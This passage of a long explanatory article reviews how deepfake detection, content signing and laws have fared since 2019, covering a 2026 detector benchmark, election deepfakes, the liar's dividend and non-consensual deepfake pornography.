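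### The 2026 benchmark

By 2026, anyone could generate an entire scene of someone speaking without filming anybody. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test for this kind of fake. They took 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking, used an AI model to write a description of each, and gave the descriptions to seven video generators. For the three open-source generators, they also made versions that started from the first frame of the real clip. The resulting 2,420 silent fakes closely match the real clips in setting and framing.

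They then ran nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.697, down from 0.899 on a benchmark of face-swaps and talking faces. Some did worse than guessing. One had an AUC of 0.136 on videos from Grok Imagine, so it ranked the fake as more authentic than the real video about 86 percent of the time.

People did no better overall than the best detector. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6 percent of the fakes and recognized 76.0 percent of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues call the first figure close to chance, which is a little harsh, since the volunteers called only 24 percent of real clips fake. The average of their error rates on fakes and real clips was 35.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the best detector at the cut-off where it made both errors equally often.

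The most encouraging result for detection comes from an extra experiment in which the team retrained the best detector on videos from a single open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, using only the clips of official statements. They then tested it on the other kinds of scene, including videos from four commercial generators that were not in its training data.

| Generator | AUC, 2019 training data | AUC, retrained | Fakes caught by people |
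|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 0.665 | 0.968 | 76.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.766 | 0.956 | 47.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.883 | 0.931 | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.710 | 0.699 | 58.5% |

So most of the failure on three of these generators came from old training data, and the new fakes still contain traces that software can find. This is strong evidence that detection is still possible. But a developer can't know in advance which generator's videos will improve a detector. Retraining on a different generator, Wan 2.2, left the average almost unchanged, and training on a third, LTX 2.3, lowered it.

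Software already does well on some fakes that people can't detect. The volunteers caught only 25.2 percent of the LTX 2.3 videos that started from a real frame, and they called real clips fake about as often. Three of the detectors had AUCs between 0.795 and 0.838 on the same videos. Software may do even better on photographs. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a study in which software far outperformed people on still images, though people may have kept an edge on video.

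Neither *DF26* nor the earlier benchmarks tested person-specific detectors like Farid's, but they do show that Memon was right about general detectors used off the shelf on unfamiliar video. "It may never work" goes further than the evidence, because retraining can recover much of the lost accuracy until the next generation of fakes arrives.

### Has faking become expensive?

Turek had hoped that detectors would make faking too costly for small groups, but it has become cheaper. The fakes that people found hardest to spot were made with LTX 2.3, a model that is free to download, and Shykula and colleagues needed about three minutes on one high-end graphics chip to make each video.

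Detectors could still add to that cost if forgers had to keep revising their fakes to get past them. But DARPA concedes that forgers can often fool statistical detectors "with limited additional resources." Some evasions need hardly any. Chandra and colleagues found that audio detectors missed many more fakes when there was music in the background. Scientific American pointed out in a critique of the Facebook contest that a forger can also polish a fake by hand to remove the traces that detectors rely on.

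For Turek's plan to work, a forger would also have to expect someone to run a good detector before the video spreads. A detector in a government laboratory or newsroom doesn't make forgery harder for someone who only needs a clip to circulate for a day.

### Signing the real thing

Authentication marks genuine footage instead of trying to detect fakes, so it doesn't have to keep up with forgers' methods. When someone takes a picture, the camera computes a hash, a short string of numbers that changes if the file changes. It then signs the hash with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that device and that the file is unchanged. Editing software that supports the system adds a signed record of each change.

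Signing also has limits. A camera that films a fake playing on a screen will still sign the footage. A missing signature doesn't show that a video is fake, because most real footage has none. When a social network recompresses a video, the file no longer matches its hash. The network then has to preserve the old record and sign a new one, or the video can't be traced back to its source.

Harwell called such a system "a far-off proposal," but many of the companies it depended on soon agreed on a format. In 2021, Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Truepic and others founded a coalition that publishes a common standard, known to the public as Content Credentials. In 2023, Leica released the first camera that signs photographs this way, and in 2025 Google built the standard into the Pixel 10's camera app.

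Websites have been slower. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A camera maker can add signatures on its own, but viewers benefit only if the platform keeps and displays the record. McGregor's ten-year estimate runs until December 2028. Phone makers had started well before then, but the platforms still had most of their work to do.

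### What Farid thinks now

In 2018, Farid told the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation that "the adversary will always win," a comment that Futurism reprinted. He added that if forensic researchers succeeded, making a convincing fake would take more time, effort, skill and risk. This conditional hope was close to Turek's.

By 2026, he had become gloomier about human vision. Schaper, in *World's Best Deepfake Expert Can't Detect AI Videos*, cites a New York Times report in which he said "I don't trust anything" and predicted that our visual system would be "utterly useless" within a year or two. He still does forensic work, however. Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, describes him examining shadows, reflections and the physics of a scene, although better fakes are making this harder.

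The two positions are compatible because measuring a picture can reveal errors that the eye misses. If a single nearby lamp lights the scene, for instance, lines drawn from points on each shadow through the matching points on the objects should all meet at the lamp. An analyst can draw those lines on a picture that looks real and find that they don't meet. But this takes time, a suitable scene and someone who knows how to do it.

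## The harms foreseen, and what happened

The researchers in Harwell's articles wanted better detectors because of the harm they expected fakes to cause. In June 2019 they talked mostly about elections, and some also feared that people would stop believing real footage. Men were already using deepfakes to humiliate women, as Harwell had reported six months earlier.

### The Pelosi video

On May 22, 2019, Nancy Pelosi told an audience at the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that President Trump's refusal to cooperate with congressional investigations amounted to a "coverup". By the next day, an altered video of the speech in which she seemed to slur her words was spreading on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Harwell reported that Post journalists and outside researchers had concluded that someone slowed the footage to about 75 percent of its original speed. Some outlets wrote that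 it was slowed "by 75 percent", which would have made the clip four times its original length.

Slowing a recording to three-quarters speed makes it a third longer and lowers its pitch by about five semitones. A voice that much deeper might have revealed the edit, and the editor seems to have raised the pitch to bring it closer to Pelosi's own. One copy on Facebook had more than 2.3 million views by Friday morning. Trump tweeted a different clip, a Fox News montage of moments when Pelosi paused or stumbled at a news conference, although The Independent wrote in a headline that the videos had gone viral "with Trump's help".

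Farid told Harwell that deepfakes were a real threat, but that this low-tech fake pointed to a larger one, since too many people are "willing to believe the worst in people that we disagree with." If he was right, better fakes should matter less than the June article suggested, because crude ones already convince the people most ready to believe them.

### Elections from 2020 to 2025

Three weeks later, Harwell wrote that researchers thought it was only a matter of time before someone used deepfakes for maximum damage, "potentially on the eve of a White House vote." The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later wrote, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, that such fears about the 2020 election were "not borne out". They mentioned this only in passing and gave no count of deepfakes for that year. Still, a deepfake that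 did such damage to a presidential campaign would have been hard to miss.

The closest match to the predicted fake was a January 2024 robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio and said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the consultant could have hired a voice impersonator instead, and that rules against such calls had existed for years. It's unclear whether the call stopped anyone from voting.

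Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

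A few hundred dollars is still much more than $1, which would matter to someone who wanted a thousand different fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that making misinformation was never the hard part. It still has to reach people, who mostly accept what already fits their views. The counts they cite support this. The News Literacy Project, which catalogs false claims, found low-tech fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in the 2024 US election, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. Farid had made a similar point about the Pelosi video.

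The German Marshall Fund's database for the 2024 elections, begun in September 2023, has 133 entries. It is probably incomplete, because any such list is likely to miss local races and private messages. But other reviews found much the same. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute counted only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the 2024 European elections, and that these circulated among people who already agreed with them. Brookings described a general consensus that AI was not widely used to deceive voters in the US general election, but warned that the evidence amounted to snapshots. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the deepfakes came from accounts with little visibility and reached small audiences. It also warned that a few believable fakes, released at a tense moment, could do more harm than many poor ones.

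### The 2026 midterms

The 2026 midterms had far more AI content. By May, researchers at Wesleyan University who track political advertising had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), published on September 4, reported 164, with just under $80 million spent on them. *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026) gives the researchers' October count as 289 ads and $187 million, compared with under $50,000 for the 2024 election season.

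Republican candidates and their allies paid for 82 percent of the ads and accounted for about $169 million, or 90 percent, of the spending. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives their share of the ads as 90 percent, apparently confusing it with their share of the spending.

These totals undercount AI in political ads, because the researchers could include only the uses they recognized or others had reported. In September, 69 percent of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer about AI. But the totals overcount deepfakes, because an ad could qualify for having AI-made scenery. The dollar figures measure what sponsors spent to run the ads.

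The ads don't seem to have decided the election. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on Republican strategists who were still learning to use AI after heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. In North Carolina, the Republican state senator Michael Lee ran an ad showing his opponent, a yoga teacher named Jessica Bichler, tied in knots like a pretzel. Bichler won 53 percent to 47.

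Wright concluded from results like these that the ads "clearly didn't resonate", but the results can't establish that. Democrats won across the country, so a Republican with an effective AI ad could still have lost, by a smaller margin. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar races with and without AI ads, or show the ads to a random half of a group of voters.

Some evidence also suggests that deepfakes can persuade. In a Utah Valley University study described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, people rated deepfakes at least as credible as real videos, and the fakes moved opinion just as much. This is compatible with the midterm results, because if a genuine attack ad changes few votes, an equally persuasive fake will also change few.

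Many of the 2026 ads weren't meant to fool anyone. Lee's carried a notice that AI was "definitely used" to make it. Lyu had worried in 2019 about this kind of video, which people watch even though they know it is fake, and his worry has held up better than the prediction of an election-eve hoax. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact after the 2024 election that deepfakes had "seemingly quite effectively" stirred up partisan animus and helped entrench misleading views of candidates. After the midterms, experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) likewise thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. Nobody has measured that harm well, so it is too early to call the 2026 ads harmless.

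### Doubt about real footage

Harwell's June article used Trump as an example of the liar's dividend, the gain from dismissing real footage as fake. Trump apologized in 2016 for his remarks about assaulting women on the *Access Hollywood* recording, but later told people that the video was doctored. He could make that claim without a deepfake because people knew convincing fakes were possible.

Harwell's main foreign example was a video from Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people said he was dead. In December the vice president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The government then released a New Year's address in which Bongo's face looked stiff and his eyes seemed out of sync with his jaw. A political rival, Bruno Ben Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week after the address, soldiers attempted a coup and failed.

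*The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (Mother Jones, March 2019) reported that experts couldn't be sure whether the address was a deepfake. Farid compared it with earlier videos of Bongo, found that the speech patterns didn't match, and said "Something doesn't look right". Deeptrace Labs, a company that detected fake videos, did not believe it was a deepfake. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist, thought the government was hiding how ill the president was, but that the man in the video was Bongo and a stroke could explain the changes.

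Later opinion supported Deeptrace and Ona Essangui. According to MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad*, forensic analysis has not shown the video to be a deepfake, and Bongo's appearance was most likely due to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

The case also exposes a weakness in both detectors Harwell described in June. Skeptics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, or 6.5 a minute. Li, Chang and Lyu had taken 10 a minute as normal, so by that standard a real video of a sick man would look fake. Farid's team built its method on a person's habitual facial expressions and head movements, which a stroke can also change. A system trained on Bongo's older speeches might well have rejected a genuine new one.

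The effect of the deepfake claims on Gabon is harder to judge. Gizmodo says that such false claims helped spark the coup. But the soldiers cited the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president, and they could have concluded the same from a genuine video of an ailing Bongo. The case also doesn't fit Chesney and Citron's definition neatly, since it was Bongo's opponents who called the video fake, and he had nothing to gain from that. It does show that a government can lose the ability to prove something simple, such as that its president is alive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had similar trouble in March 2026, during the war in Iran, when people called a real video of him AI-generated.

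### The cheerleader case

In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone, 50, of sending deepfakes of girls on her daughter's cheerleading squad to their parents and coaches. The best-known video showed one of the girls vaping. The girl said it was not her, and news organizations around the world repeated the allegation.

At a hearing that May, prosecutors said they could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video. Harwell reported the reversal in The Washington Post and noted that the Post was among the outlets that had featured the case. The paper had shown the broadcast clip to three forensic experts, who thought it "highly unlikely" to be a deepfake, partly because a hazy cloud of exhaled vapor would be extremely hard to fake. They added that the clip's quality was too poor for a firm conclusion.

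The original claim rested on very little evidence. The arresting officer told the Daily Dot that he had relied on his "naked eye" (Thalen, *Case against ‘deepfake mom’ falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*). The police had only a phone recording of the clip playing on what looked like a laptop, not the video file itself. Even a good detector might have struggled with that recording, because filming a screen can destroy the traces it looks for in the original file. The Daily Dot had published its doubts in April, several weeks before the hearing.

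Prosecutors still alleged that Spone had harassed the girls with messages from a disguised number and that one of the pictures had been altered to make a girl appear unclothed. A judge sent the case to trial on three counts of cyber harassment of a child and one of harassment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment*.

Farid told Harwell that this might be a case of "That's not me, that's a deepfake". If so, a teenager in trouble with her cheerleading squad benefited from what Chesney and Citron call the liar's dividend, and the harm fell on Spone, who received death threats and whose reputation was ruined. The usual examples of the liar's dividend involve politicians, but opponents and reporters have every reason to check a politician's denial. In Bucks County, the police believed the teenager's denial, and much of the press relied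 on the police.

### Does crying fake work?

The best test is *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. They gave 15,287 people reports of scandals involving real politicians, some as text and some as video. Participants then saw a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. The researchers compared this response with an apology and with no response.

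When a scandal was reported in text, falsely calling the story fake raised support for the politician by about 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations, more than apologizing or staying silent did. If support follows a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle to about the 57th or 58th percentile. This modest effect could matter in a close race. Denials worked less well against video, and the false claims didn't lower people's general trust in the media.

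In these experiments, the liar's dividend was real but weakest for video, the medium that Memon and others were most worried about in 2019. That may change if seeing more fakes makes people more likely to doubt real recordings. The study came out in February 2025, before Veo 3 and Sora 2 made realistic video easy for anyone to generate. In Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, experts again worried that voters would start to doubt what was real.

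At least one jury has convicted a defendant whose lawyer suggested that evidence against him might be AI-generated. Prosecutors had charged the defendant, Guy Reffitt, with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

### The women who were already targets

Harwell's December 2018 article opened with a woman in her 40s whose face had been put onto the body of a pornographic actress. A man who wanted the video had uploaded 491 photos of her, many from her Facebook account, to a deepfake site and offered to pay. Volunteers on the site delivered it in two days. According to the reprint in The Philadelphia Inquirer, several people who made such videos to order told the Post that the going rate was about $20 each. The woman tried to find the man, but he had deleted his posts and his account.

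She was a private citizen, as many targets were by then. Forum users asked for videos of coworkers, classmates and friends. The owner of one site told Harwell that more than 20,000 people visited it every day. Others used deepfakes to silence women in public life. In April 2018, a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread by the thousands across Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, sometimes with her home address attached. When she went to the police, officers refused to file a report.

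In June 2019, as Congress held its hearing on deepfakes, HuffPost interviewed six women whose faces had appeared in fake pornography and complained that public discussion had focused on hypothetical political harm. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor and president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, said that the harm to women was "happening now" and that people seemed to have forgotten the technology began with it. The criticism fits Harwell's June article well, since it mentions deepfake pornography only once, in a list, but has several paragraphs on the worries of campaign officials. It is a little unfair to Harwell himself, who had already written a long article about deepfake pornography.

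A better deepfake detector would have done little for these women. Ayyub told HuffPost that she had become much more cautious about what she posted, even though others had exposed the video as fake. Franks said that men could now do virtually what they could not do physically. That harm doesn't depend on whether viewers believe the video is real. The women wanted the videos taken down, and they wanted to find out who had made them. A Texas woman whom HuffPost called Kate asked the owner of a forum to remove hers. He told her that she wasn't the only woman on the page, then stopped replying.

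Kapoor and Narayanan thought people had exaggerated the danger to elections, but they agreed with victims' advocates that non-consensual images were among the real dangers of AI.

### Laws since 2019

Harwell wrote in June 2019 that "no law regulates deepfakes" and that some experts wanted to adapt the laws on libel and identity fraud. That is no longer true. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI-made election content or require a label on it (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*).

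These laws don't seem to have made campaigns use less AI. Gueorguieva and her colleagues ran detection tools on text and images from the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. AI content increased, and campaigns often failed to disclose it. Candidates in states with such laws used modestly less of it in federal races, but not in state or local ones. However, the laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" material, and the researchers counted all AI content, so they could have missed a drop in deceptive content alone. Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that AI in political ads was still unregulated at the federal level in October 2026.

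Lawmakers went further on sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Citron had asked Congress for something close to this in 2019, when she said platforms should have to take down harmful fakes once they knew about them. If a site owner ignored a woman in Kate's position today, federal regulators could act against him if US law reaches him. The law does less for the woman in Harwell's article who couldn't find out who had ordered the video.

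The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In Harwell's December 2018 article, Farid had compared technology companies to a biologist who releases a virus to see what happens. The EU ban holds the people who supply the technology responsible, as he wanted, but it came eight years after the woman in that article found her face in someone else's video.
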